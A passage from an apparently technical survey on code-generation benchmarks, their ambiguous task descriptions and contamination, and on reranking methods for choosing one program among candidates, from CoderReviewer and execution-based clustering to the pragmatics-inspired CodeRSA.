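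Adding tests doesn't make a description any clearer. Liu and colleagues list vague descriptions as a separate flaw of these benchmarks, one that can make a capable model look incapable. More tests may even make this problem worse. Suppose the reference solution for "remove duplicates from a list" keeps the first copy of each number, and the only test input is `[1, 2, 3]`. A program that returns the sorted distinct values passes. If a new test uses `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, that program fails, though it still follows a reasonable reading of the description. The same may have happened with Task 294. If its original assertions resemble the w3resource list, a program that returns the largest number would have passed them and failed only on extra inputs with decimals. The drop in score from a benchmark to its stricter version therefore can't be read as a count of bugs, because some of the newly failed programs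 follow a different reading of the description that the old tests didn't rule out.

EvalPlus limits the damage with contracts, lines of code that specify which inputs are allowed, such as `n > 0`. The researchers wrote them for 83 of the HumanEval tasks. The system discards any test input that breaks the contract, so a program doesn't fail for its handling of negative numbers if the task was only about positive ones. A contract for task 294 that allowed only integers and strings would make the two numerical readings give the same answers, so the ambiguity between them would no longer affect the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that contracts could also supplement the description in the prompt. Contracts wouldn't help with an ambiguity about ordinary inputs, such as whether to keep one copy of a duplicate or none.

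MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as MBPP but far fewer tasks. According to notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard, it started with 399 of the hand-verified tasks. In April 2024 the EvalPlus team cut these to 378 and predicted that this would raise scores by about 4 points. The removed tasks had wrong tests, which EvalPlus traces to the original MBPP. Two months later, the team corrected the reference solutions for three more tasks, including 102 and 459. Richter and Papadakis still list both as flawed in 2026. Correcting a reference solution changes which answer counts as correct, but that change can't be inferred from an unchanged task description.

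Here is how the four versions compare:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tests per task | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 on average | |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 764 on average | New tests, rewritten solutions |
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | |
| MBPP+ | 378 | About 35 times as many | New tests, hand-verified tasks only |

Uniyal and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing*, adapted MBPP to deal with unclear descriptions more directly. They clarified the task requirements and accepted several forms of answer where the description doesn't specify one. If a description doesn't mention the format of the result, a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) may be as good an answer as a list, and a fair test can accept both. If a description could mean either the largest number or the largest integer, it has to be changed, because a user who wanted one would be badly served by the other. These changes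 make the benchmark a fairer test of programming, but clarifying the descriptions removes the ambiguity that a researcher studying it would want to observe.

### Near-perfect scores and remembered answers

The best scores on all four benchmarks are now close to the maximum. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 98.17% on HumanEval, from CompassMax-V3-Thinking. The best scores on the other benchmarks are 95.12% on HumanEval+, 98.4% on MBPP and 97.88% on MBPP+. These scores correspond to three failed tasks on HumanEval, eight on HumanEval+ and eight on MBPP+.

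With so few failures left, the quality of individual tasks matters a great deal. If all 12 flawed tasks that Richter and Papadakis name are in MBPP+, a model that fails only eight tasks must have passed at least four of the flawed ones. An assertion in the prompt may have revealed the right reading, or the model's usual reading may have matched the tests. But the model may also have seen the answers, so beyond a certain point, a higher score on such tasks is slightly worrying.

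In Richter and Papadakis's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model from 2025, scored 92.9% on HumanEval+ and 79.7% on MBPP+ with one attempt at each task. With 25 attempts, it still failed about 15% of the MBPP+ tasks, compared with about 4% of those in HumanEval+. Missing requirements and faulty tests are likelier reasons for the repeated MBPP+ failures than difficult programming, because the tasks are beginner's exercises. They would also explain why the model fails fewer tasks in HumanEval+, which has longer descriptions and worked examples. The gap between 79.7% and the best listed score for MBPP+ may partly come from differences in how many assertions the prompts show.

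Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks in a model's training data, makes all these scores harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues wrote new tasks for HumanEval because Codex had trained on much of the code published on GitHub, including solutions to many existing problem sets. Austin and colleagues searched their own training data for lines from MBPP's reference solutions and found that more than half of the lines matched a single document for only 32 of the 974 tasks. Those precautions were reasonable in 2021, but both teams then published their tasks and solutions, so models trained since could have learned from them. EvalPlus's leaderboard leaves model developers responsible for avoiding contamination.

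In a study of ambiguity, contamination does more harm than just inflating scores. A model that has memorised the solution to task 294 will return the largest integer even when the instruction never mentions integers, and a researcher would record this recall as a correct interpretation. Memorisation can also distort experiments with deliberately damaged prompts. The damage looks worse than it is if it stops the model from recalling the solution, as Larbi and colleagues suspected in their own results, and it seems to do little harm if the model can still recall the solution from the new wording.

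Richter and Papadakis reduce this risk by also using 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 January 2025, the training cutoff of the models they tested. Models trained later may have seen those problems too, so they need to be replaced regularly with newer ones. These contest problems are also so hard that a failure is more likely to come from a poor algorithm than from a misunderstood instruction.

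High scores also leave little for a reranking method to improve. If a model fails three HumanEval tasks, even a perfect reranker could add only 1.8 percentage points to its score. Solving one of those tasks would add 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B have much more room to improve, so they are better suited to comparing ways of choosing a program. But many of their failures are ordinary bugs, so a method that improves their scores may simply be good at avoiding broken code.

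## Ways to choose one program from several candidates

Programs can be chosen by scoring the text of each candidate or by running the candidates and comparing their outputs. Scoring the text needs no test inputs and is safer when nobody has checked the code, but running the code gives direct evidence of what it does. Cao and colleagues compare their method with three that score the text: Coder, CoderReviewer and Consensus-WUCS.

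### Coder: the most probable program

Coder reranking returns the candidate c with the highest P(c | i₀), where i₀ is the user's original instruction. It needs only the token probabilities that the model already computes.

Choosing the program with the highest total probability favours short programs, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most 1. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a program of 20 tokens scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and a program of 40 tokens scores 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The shorter program's score is about eight times as high, even though the probability per token is the same. A function that contains only `return` can therefore score higher than a correct solution.

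The usual correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens |c|, which gives (1/|c|) log P(c | i₀). The two programs above then tie. But this average favours long, repetitive programs, because a line that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. If the 20-token program continues with 180 repetitive tokens at probability 0.99 each, its average probability per token (the geometric mean) rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

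*Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) showed both biases by planting bad programs among the candidates for MBPP tasks. One contained only a `return` statement, and another printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines. Coder tended to rank the first highly, and the averaged version tended to rank the second highly. A larger pool is more likely to contain such programs naturally, so accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) also found that the averaged version got worse with more samples.

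### CoderReviewer: checking the program against the instruction

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CoderReviewer, adds a check in the opposite direction. The software shows the model a candidate, followed by a request to describe it, and computes the probability that the description would be the user's instruction, word for word. The score is the product of the two probabilities:

P(c | i₀) × P(i₀ | c)

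Bayes' rule explains why this helps. It gives P(i₀ | c) = P(c | i₀) P(i₀) / P(c), and P(i₀) is the same for every candidate, so the score is proportional to P(c | i₀)² / P(c). Here P(c) is the probability of the program without any particular instruction. Dividing by it penalises generic code, such as a bare `return`, that could follow almost any request. (A language model's two estimates needn't obey Bayes' rule exactly, so this is only an approximation.)

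The Reviewer term, P(i₀ | c), is also biased, towards programs that share words with the instruction. When used alone, it favoured a third planted program that contained only a comment repeating the instruction. Multiplying the two terms reduces this bias because a candidate needs a reasonable score from both. Still, a wrong program whose variable names match words in the instruction can outrank a correct one that uses different names.

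Zhang and colleagues removed comments, standardised function names, and discarded empty or very repetitive programs before ranking. They also discarded programs that crashed on a test input, so these results do depend on running the code once. The table shows accuracy with 25 candidates per task from Codex:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP (hand-verified) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.2% | 58.8% |
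| Coder | 45.1% | 59.8% |
| Coder, averaged over tokens | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| Reviewer alone | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| CoderReviewer | 56.7% | 64.4% |
| CoderReviewer, averaged over tokens | 62.5% | 61.6% |

Coder did worse than random choice on HumanEval even after degenerate programs were removed. Without that step, its score dropped to 38.1%. A different version of CoderReviewer did best on each of the two benchmarks, and a user wouldn't know in advance which version to use.

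### Consensus-WUCS: similarity to the other candidates

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, compare the candidates with one another. WUCS, their weighted unigram consistency score, measures how many tokens two programs have in common. Let wᵢ(t) be the average probability the model gave to token t in candidate cᵢ, or zero if the token doesn't appear there. The overlap between two candidates is

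WUCS(cᵢ, cⱼ) = (1/|V|) Σₜ wᵢ(t) wⱼ(t)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Consensus-WUCS averages this overlap over the n − 1 other candidates and multiplies it by the candidate's average token probability:

score(cᵢ) = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ WUCS(cᵢ, cⱼ) × exp((1/|cᵢ|) log P(cᵢ | i₀))

An example from Jain and colleagues shows how agreement among candidates could identify a correct program even if it is the only one. The task is to remove from one string every character that occurs in another. The first program removes the right characters but returns a list, the second returns a string but removes nothing, and the third does both correctly. Each correct property appears in two of the three programs. The third program shares one property with each of the others, for a total of two, while the first and second each have a total of one. Jain and colleagues prove that this kind of count always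 finds a candidate with all the right properties if one exists and the most common value of each property is the right one.

Shared tokens are only a rough substitute for shared properties. Two programs meant to list the divisors of n may be identical except that one uses `range(1, n)` and the other uses `range(1, n + 1)`. The first omits n itself. Consensus-WUCS therefore tends to prefer a wrong program that looks like the rest of the pool.

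WUCS also favours programs with many different tokens, since they have more chances to match. Jain and colleagues designed it this way to counter repetition. When they corrected for this on HumanEval, the accuracy of WUCS with Codex fell from 55.8% to 46.2%, close to the 43.5% for random choice. Picking the program with the most varied tokens scored 51.0%. Much of the gain on HumanEval may therefore come from avoiding very short or repetitive code. On MBPP, the correction lowered accuracy by only about one point, and picking by variety did worse than random choice, so agreement probably matters more there.

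Consensus-WUCS beat the averaged versions of Reviewer and CoderReviewer in six of 15 combinations of model and benchmark and came second in eight, even though it doesn't need to run the model again on each candidate.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Differently written programs can behave identically, so Coder can return a program whose behaviour is not the most probable. Suppose that keeping first occurrences has a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over twelve programs, while sorting has 0.3, all of it on `sorted(set(xs))`. Each of the twelve programs has a probability of only 0.05, so Coder returns the sorting program. Running the candidates and grouping them by output would show that keeping first occurrences is the more probable behaviour.

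*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests that could generate up to millions of programs for a problem. AlphaCode discarded the programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A separate model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. The clustering was meant to avoid wasting submissions on equivalent programs. With ten submissions, programs that followed a less common reading of the problem could still be submitted, but a user who receives only one program gets the one from the largest cluster.

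Shi and colleagues' method, MBR-Exec, gives each pair of programs a loss of 0 if their outputs match on every test input and 1 otherwise. It returns the program with the lowest total loss, using the model's probability to break ties. Jain and colleagues point out that this amounts to choosing from the largest cluster of programs with matching outputs. MBR-Exec needs test inputs but not the correct outputs. On Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into database queries, it raised accuracy from 48.5% for a single sample to 63.6%.

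CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the model write the expected outputs for tests too. It groups programs that pass exactly the same generated tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In one example, a group of two programs that pass three tests scores 6, while a single program that passes four scores 4. With 100 candidates from Codex, CodeT solved 65.8% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 47.0% for a random candidate and 55.1% for clustering by output alone. The tests require extra computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed up to 500 generated tests for each HumanEval+ problem when it used CodeT as a baseline.

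*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduces SRank, which also considers how much the clusters' outputs overlap. This overlap can be useful evidence when several clusters give the right output on most inputs but not all. SRank reached 69.66% on HumanEval with the same Codex model.

### Two methods from May 2026

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested how much the exact voting rule matters. They used three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with 50 candidates per task. For each task, the model described ten types of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and wrote five examples of each. The researchers ran every candidate on all 50 inputs, recorded each output or type of error, and grouped candidates with identical records into clusters. Semantic Voting returns the shortest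 program from the largest cluster that ran without errors, or from the largest cluster overall if every cluster had errors.

Semantic Voting, MBR-Exec (in a modified version) and a weighted vote all scored within about two points of one another, with no statistically significant difference between Semantic Voting and either of the other two. The choice of inputs mattered more. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, Semantic Voting scored 97.2% with the structured inputs, 95.8% when the model wrote inputs directly, 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with only the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that the quality of HumanEval's test inputs was why MBR-Exec scored only 50.5% there despite doing well on MBPP.

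Jiang and colleagues' main result is that running the code beats "majority voting" by 19 to 52 points. But their majority vote also runs the code, and it discards any candidate that fails on even one generated input, including inputs the task never allowed. It did far worse than taking the first candidate with valid syntax. Compared with that simpler baseline on MBPP+, Semantic Voting was better in two of the nine settings, equal in two and worse in five. These models already solved over 90% of the tasks, so there was little room for improvement, but the results give no reason to expect a large benefit from voting with a strong model on easy tasks.

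DiffCodeGen, the subject of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, gets its inputs from fuzzing, an automated technique that keeps changing a program's input to reach new parts of its code. It fuzzes one of 18 candidates for a minute and then runs all 18 on the inputs it has found. The distance between two programs is the fraction of inputs on which they behave differently:

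d(cᵢ, cⱼ) = (inputs with different results) / (inputs both programs ran on)

DiffCodeGen divides the candidates into two clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups. It then returns the medoid of the larger cluster, the program with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. Unlike a cluster based on identical outputs, this cluster can contain programs whose outputs sometimes differ.

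On one release of LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 40.9% to 54.4% and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. On a later release, GPT-4.1 nano gained only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a central program. On the earlier release, GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% without selection and 53.4% when DiffCodeGen chose the medoid of all 18 candidates. Dividing the candidates into two clusters first raised the score to 54.4%, or about five more tasks out of 511.

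He and colleagues emphasise DiffCodeGen's speed. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes for the whole benchmark, while SkyCoder, which uses a language model to help choose a program, took 9.9 hours and was less accurate. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, DiffCodeGen scored 47.9%, below the 50.8% scored by a vote based on generated tests.

### When the popular reading is wrong

All of these clustering methods assume that correct programs behave the same way, while incorrect ones fail in different ways. AlphaCode's developers suggested this might be why choosing from the largest cluster worked best. CodeT's paper explicitly assumes that two incorrect programs are very unlikely to agree by chance.

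The assumption is sensible for ordinary bugs. It can hold even when most candidates are wrong, as long as the correct behaviour is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of a model's programs are correct and the other 70% are divided equally among seven different errors, the correct cluster will tend to be the largest.

An ambiguous instruction can break this condition because programs that follow the same unintended reading also agree with one another. Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates from a list". Six return the sorted distinct values, and four keep first occurrences, which is what the user wants. Compare this with a pool that also has four correct programs but in which the other six have unrelated bugs:

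| Candidates | Cluster sizes | Choice from the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 6 with different bugs | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Correct |
| 4 keep first occurrences, 6 sort | 6, 4 | Wrong |

For the second pool, a random choice would be right 40% of the time, but choosing from the largest cluster would always be wrong. MBR-Exec also returns a sorting program, because it gives each sorting program a loss of 4 and each keep-first program a loss of 6. CodeT may favour the wrong reading even more strongly, because the same model writes the tests. If six of ten generated tests accept only the sorting programs and the other four accept only the keep-first programs, the sorting programs score 6 × 6 = 36 and the keep-first programs score 4 × 4 = 16.

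Drawing more candidates makes a majority vote less accurate when most programs follow the unintended reading. If each program has a 40% chance of following the intended reading and a 60% chance of following the other, a majority vote among ten candidates returns the intended program about 27% of the time, breaking ties at random. With 50 candidates, this falls to about 8%.

Better test inputs can separate the two readings but still can't show which one the user meant. The split could serve as a warning that the instruction is unclear, but a method that returns only the winning program discards this information.

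He and colleagues acknowledge that DiffCodeGen can fail when an instruction is ambiguous or when most candidates share a misconception, though they consider such cases rare. When an instruction is ambiguous, candidates can follow different readings and so do different things. The choice of which candidate to fuzz can then matter, because inputs that thoroughly exercise one reading's code may miss the cases where another reading differs. He and colleagues argue that this choice shouldn't matter much, since they expect all candidates generated from the same description to do the same thing.

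Jiang and colleagues' results include 119 errors in which a correct candidate existed but Semantic Voting chose a wrong one. The errors involved 52 problems, 34 of which recurred in at least two settings, so bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain them all. Popular misreadings may account for some, but greedy decoding would probably follow a popular misreading too, and it gave a correct program in 88 of the 119 cases. Other causes, such as poor inputs or the preference for programs that never raise an error, could matter more.

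Unlike vote counting, CoderReviewer uses the instruction again after the model has written the candidates, so it could sometimes select a program that follows a less popular reading. Someone describing `sorted(set(xs))` would probably mention sorting, so "remove duplicates from a list" is a more natural description of a program that keeps first occurrences. Suppose a sorting program has P(c | i₀) = 0.06 and P(i₀ | c) = 0.005, while a keep-first program has 0.04 and 0.02. Coder uses only the first probability, so it selects the sorting program. CoderReviewer multiplies the two, getting 0.0003 and 0.0008, and selects the keep-first program. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate misread instructions from ordinary bugs, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

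## Choosing by asking what else the user could have said

CoderReviewer estimates how likely the user's instruction is given a program, but it doesn't compare that instruction with specific others the user could have typed. People often make such comparisons. If a colleague says that some of the tests passed, most listeners conclude that some failed, because someone who had seen every test pass would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this by assuming that speakers cooperate and choose words that help the listener. The Rational Speech Act model (RSA) expresses Grice's idea mathematically, and Cao and colleagues' reranking method, CodeRSA, applies it to programs.

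### The Rational Speech Act model

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model for a game in which one person uses a single word to pick out one of three shapes. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) gives a more general form with three layers, written here for a program c and an instruction i.

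The first layer is the literal listener, who takes the instruction at face value:

L₀(c | i) ∝ fits(i, c) × P(c)

Here fits(i, c) is 1 if program c satisfies instruction i and 0 if it doesn't. P(c) is the prior, the probability of the program before anyone has given an instruction. The symbol ∝ means the values still need rescaling to add up to one.

The second layer is the pragmatic speaker, a modelled user who has a program in mind and prefers instructions that would lead the literal listener to it:

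S₁(i | c) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(c | i) − cost(i)))

The cost is the effort of giving the instruction, and α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best one. If α is 1 and all instructions cost the same, this becomes

S₁(i | c) = L₀(c | i) / Σᵢ′ L₀(c | i′)

where the sum runs over every instruction the speaker could have used. The third layer, the pragmatic listener, works backwards from the speaker's choice to the program:

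L₁(c | i) ∝ S₁(i | c) × P(c)

Consider a user who types "return the distinct elements". One program keeps the elements in their original order and another sorts them, and both fit. The user could also have typed "return the distinct elements in sorted order", which fits only the second program. If the two programs are equally common, the model gives these values:

| | Order-keeping program | Sorting program |
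|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, plain wording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Literal listener, "in sorted order" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's probability of the plain wording | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, plain wording | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A user who wanted sorting would have asked for it two times out of three, so the plain wording is evidence against sorting. Dividing 1 and 1/3 by their sum gives the last row.

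The pragmatic listener can choose the order-keeping program even when sorting has the higher prior. If sorting has a prior of 0.6, the speaker's probability of using the plain wording for it is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The listener then compares 0.4 × 1 with 0.6 × 0.375 and gives the order-keeping program a probability of 0.64. A vote among candidates with the same 60–40 split would return the sorting program. The pragmatic listener also chooses sorting once its prior rises above about 0.71.

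The inference is weaker when longer instructions take more effort to write. Suppose the effort of adding "in sorted order" halves the odds that a user who wants the sorting program chooses the longer instruction. The probability that this user chooses the plain wording then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Given the plain wording, the probability of the order-keeping program falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because the user may have wanted sorting but not bothered to mention it.

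### Do people talk this way?

Frank and Goodman tested their model by asking one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another group to bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for bets on words and 0.99 for bets on objects.

The result for listeners is weaker evidence than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that only about 17% of the original trials had an ambiguity that this reasoning could resolve. In about a third, the word applied to just one object, so anyone would get it right. In three new experiments, RSA fitted listeners' answers no better than a literal listener model that used only the word's meaning and which objects people tend to mention.

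A code model can use this method without imitating human listeners, but the method does depend on users behaving roughly like the pragmatic speaker. The evidence for that is better, since Sikos and colleagues also found that the people who chose the words were informative. But choosing between "blue" and "circle" for a shape on a screen is very different from describing a program, where the writer may not have noticed a second reading. If a user never thought about order, the fact that they didn't mention it is no evidence about which order they want.

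### Success with small sets of programs

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, applied RSA to programs that users describe through examples instead of words. In a small version of the problem, an unbroken line fills some or all of a row of four cells, and a user marks the two middle cells as filled. Four lines fit, since the line might stop there or extend left, right or both ways, and a literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25. The pragmatic listener gives 0.31 to the line that stops at the marked cells and 0.19 to the line that fills the whole row, because a user with the whole row in mind would more likely have marked its ends.

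The full experiment used patterns of coloured animals and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid, with 17,976 distinct patterns and 343 possible examples, each a single symbol in one cell. Forty-eight people tried to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to reproduce ten patterns. They placed one symbol at a time and saw the robot's best guess after each. On average, people needed 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several said they could show the pragmatic robot the corners of a pattern and it would infer the size, while the literal robot needed pebbles around the outside to rule out larger patterns.

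The calculation is slow because its running time grows with the square of the number of programs. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster method, which runs the full model in advance on simulated conversations and condenses the results into one fixed ranking of all the programs. When a user gives an example, the system discards the programs that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked one left. This was over 100 times faster. In a test with 3,500 patterns for matching strings of zeros and ones, eight people communicated 94% of their targets to the ranking system and 66% to a literal one. The test was small, with 32 attempts per system, but the difference is large.

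The researchers also replayed the symbols people had placed for the literal robot in the grid experiment. The full pragmatic model identified 75% of the patterns from these symbols, compared with 64% for the literal model. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on users learning what the pragmatic robot expects.

Pu and colleagues prove that the ranking is exact, even though it ignores the user's example, when the user gives only one example and every example either fits a program or doesn't. The two programs for "return the distinct elements" show why. The literal listener gives both programs 0.5 for the plain wording, so the speaker's probabilities differ only because each 0.5 is divided by a different total. The alternatives add up to 0.5 for the order-keeping program and 1.5 for the sorting program. With equal priors, the choice between programs that fit an instruction equally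 well depends only on which other instructions are on the list.

### The trouble with listing every instruction

The grid experiment had a complete list of 343 examples. Ordinary language has no such list, and leaving out one instruction can change the answer. The user who typed "return the distinct elements" could also have typed "return the distinct elements in their original order", which fits only the order-keeping program. Adding this third instruction raises that program's total from 0.5 to 1.5, the same as the sorting program's. The speaker's probability of using the plain wording is then 1/3 for both programs, so the pragmatic listener gives each program 0.5 instead of favoring the order-keeping one.

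The shorter list is reasonable if nobody would think to mention the original order, and the longer one is reasonable if people who care about order usually specify it. Goodman and Frank describe where alternatives come from as one of the theory's open problems, and they fix the alternatives in advance in their own examples.

Schuster, Ansar and colleagues (2024), in *SpreadNaLa*, tried sampling the alternatives from a language model. They collected 1,300 questions about spreadsheet formulas from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote up to ten formulas and then a description of each formula. The RSA calculation used these formulas as the possible programs and the descriptions as the possible instructions. The table gives the share of formulas that matched the reference exactly, and the share that a human checker judged correct in a sample of 100 questions:

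| Method | Exact match | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one formula | 5.77% | 36% |
| CoderReviewer | 5.85% | 39% |
| RSA | 3.15% | 27% |

RSA did worse than not reranking, probably because of how it scores candidates. Part of the gap between the first and last rows could come from the candidates themselves, since the single formula came from greedy decoding and the ten candidates from more random sampling. But CoderReviewer reranked candidates sampled in the same way and did slightly better than the single formula.

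Schuster and colleagues suspect the problem was the sampled descriptions, which differed in style from the originals. The Stack Overflow questions average 98 words, while the sample description in GPT-3.5's prompt was one short sentence. Such a sentence isn't a realistic alternative for someone asking for help on a website. GPT-3.5 may also assign a formula different probabilities because two descriptions differ in style, and the calculation would treat that as a difference in meaning.

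### Descriptions written from the candidates

Cao and colleagues also sample the alternatives in the first version of CodeRSA, from February 2025. (Vera Demberg, a linguist, is an author of both papers.) The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the original instruction, i₀.
2. It reads each candidate and writes an instruction for it. The prompt includes one sample function with its description, to show the format.
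3. The software computes log P(c | i) for every candidate c under all eleven instructions, the original and the ten new ones. This makes 110 values.
4. It scores each candidate by comparing its value under i₀ with its values under all eleven instructions, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

The ten new descriptions are induced instructions. The reasoning is that if an instruction is ambiguous, the candidates will follow different readings, and describing each candidate will make its reading explicit. A candidate that keeps the original order might be described as "remove repeated elements while preserving their order", and one that sorts as "return the unique elements in ascending order". The list of alternatives then covers the readings that are likely under the model, but it can't cover a reading that none of the candidates follow.

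CodeRSA uses the model's probability P(c | i) as the literal listener, which replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a program fits. It treats all instructions as equally costly and all candidates as equally likely in advance. Under these assumptions the RSA formula would score a candidate by P(c | i₀) / Σᵢ P(c | i). Cao and colleagues use logarithms instead:

R(i₀ | c) = − log P(c | i₀) / Σᵢ log P(c | i)

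The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the fraction is positive and the minus sign puts the score between −1 and 0. A score near 0 means the program is much more probable under the original instruction than under most of the others. If the program were equally probable under all eleven instructions, the score would be −1/11, or about −0.091.

Suppose the two programs above each have a probability of 0.5 under the plain wording, while under "in sorted order" the order-keeping program has a probability of 0.01 and the sorting program 0.9. The order-keeping program then scores −0.69/5.30, or −0.13, and the sorting program −0.69/0.80, or −0.87. So CodeRSA returns the order-keeping program, as the pragmatic listener did.

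The logarithms also change how much each instruction affects the score. An instruction unrelated to the program adds almost nothing to the sum in the RSA formula, but it adds the most in the CodeRSA score. If a program has a log-probability of −20 under the original instruction, −25 under a second instruction and −100 under an unrelated third, its CodeRSA score is −20/145, or −0.14. If the third value were −200, the score would improve to −0.08, even though the program would fit the user's request no better. The RSA formula gives 0.993 in both cases.

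The score also largely cancels the effect of a program's length. A program with twice as many tokens, each about as predictable as before, has log-probabilities about twice as large under every instruction, so the ratio stays about the same. CodeRSA therefore avoids most of Coder's bias towards short programs.

### The first test of CodeRSA

Cao and colleagues describe a HumanEval task on which this mattered. The program must return the greatest positive integer that appears in a list at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there isn't one. One candidate, code_01, did this. Another, code_09, was shorter and left out both the word "greatest" and the −1. Coder and CoderReviewer both chose code_09:

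| | code_01 | code_09 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the original instruction | −29.24 | −21.12 |
| Average under the ten induced instructions | about −61 | about −38 |
| CodeRSA score | −0.0458 | −0.0533 |

The averages follow from the published scores. Under the original instruction, code_09 is over 3,000 times as probable as code_01. But code_09 is also fairly probable under the other instructions, especially the one the model wrote from code_09, which matches the program's details more closely than the user's words do. CodeRSA chose code_01 because its probability under the original instruction is higher relative to its probability under the others.

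For the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 300 candidates for each HumanEval task. The researchers drew 50 tasks at random with ten candidates each, ran every method on them, and repeated this ten times. These are the average selection accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 3.0 points |
| Coder | 48% | 5.9 points |
| CoderReviewer | 51% | 4.3 points |
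| CodeRSA | 55% | 4.4 points |

CodeRSA's lead over CoderReviewer is two tasks out of 50. CodeRSA scored lower in only one of the ten rounds, which is encouraging, but the rounds were not independent. Each drew from the same 164 tasks, so a typical task appeared in about three rounds.

A more serious gap is that no baseline corrects for program length. Coder used the total probability of each program, without the averaging over tokens that raised its score by 15 points in Zhang and colleagues' HumanEval test. Some of CodeRSA's advantage could therefore come from being unaffected by program length rather than from reasoning about the user.

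Cao and colleagues also tested the RSA formula without logarithms, and it had the lowest average accuracy of all the methods they compared. This agrees with the spreadsheet result. Whole programs have such tiny probabilities that a modest difference in fit becomes an enormous ratio. For example, if a candidate's log-probability is −21 under the original instruction and −11 under its own description, the second probability is about 22,000 times the first. The sum then consists almost entirely of one term. Taking logarithms prevents this, but the successful score therefore departs somewhat from the theory that inspired it.

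The experiment also doesn't show that CodeRSA resolves ambiguity. HumanEval's descriptions are mostly clear, and code_09 left out two stated requirements rather than implementing a different reading of its instruction. CodeRSA may be useful for catching programs that do only part of what was asked, but a test of ambiguity would need instructions with two reasonable readings and a record of which one the user meant.

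The method also takes a lot of computation. For ten candidates, Coder needs ten probability calculations and CoderReviewer needs 20, while CodeRSA needs 110 and must first write ten descriptions. On one Nvidia A100 processor, 500 tasks took nearly eight hours, or almost a minute each. Doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the computation.

Ten candidate programs seldom follow ten different readings of an instruction. If seven of them keep the original order, the model will probably describe the same behaviour seven times in slightly different words, and the first version of CodeRSA counts each description as a separate instruction the user could have given. Cao and colleagues later merged equivalent descriptions, and in 2026 they replaced the merging with comparisons between pairs of candidates.

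## How equivalent phrasings distort the choice, and how clustering corrects it

The pragmatic speaker's formula divides a program's probability under the user's instruction by the sum of its probabilities under every instruction on the list. Every instruction adds a term to that sum, even if it only rewords another, so a request with seven wordings counts seven times. The resulting distortion is paraphrase dilution. The derivation and examples in the next two parts don't come from the CodeRSA paper, and their numbers are invented.

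### Extra copies of the user's own request

Suppose a candidate c has a probability of a under the original instruction i₀ and b under a rival, an instruction that asks for different behaviour. The list contains the rival once and the user's instruction r times, counting the original, and the program has the same probability under every copy. The speaker's probability of choosing the original is then

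S₁(i₀ | c) = a / (r × a + b) = 1 / (r + b/a)

A candidate that suits the user's instruction much better than it suits the rival has a small b/a and so a high score. Extra copies don't change the order of the candidates, because r is the same for all of them, but they bring the scores closer together. If b/a is 0.1 for one candidate and 1 for another, their scores are 0.91 and 0.50 when r is 1, but 0.12 and 0.11 when r is 8. As r grows, both scores approach 1/r, and the user's choice of words has almost no influence on the result.

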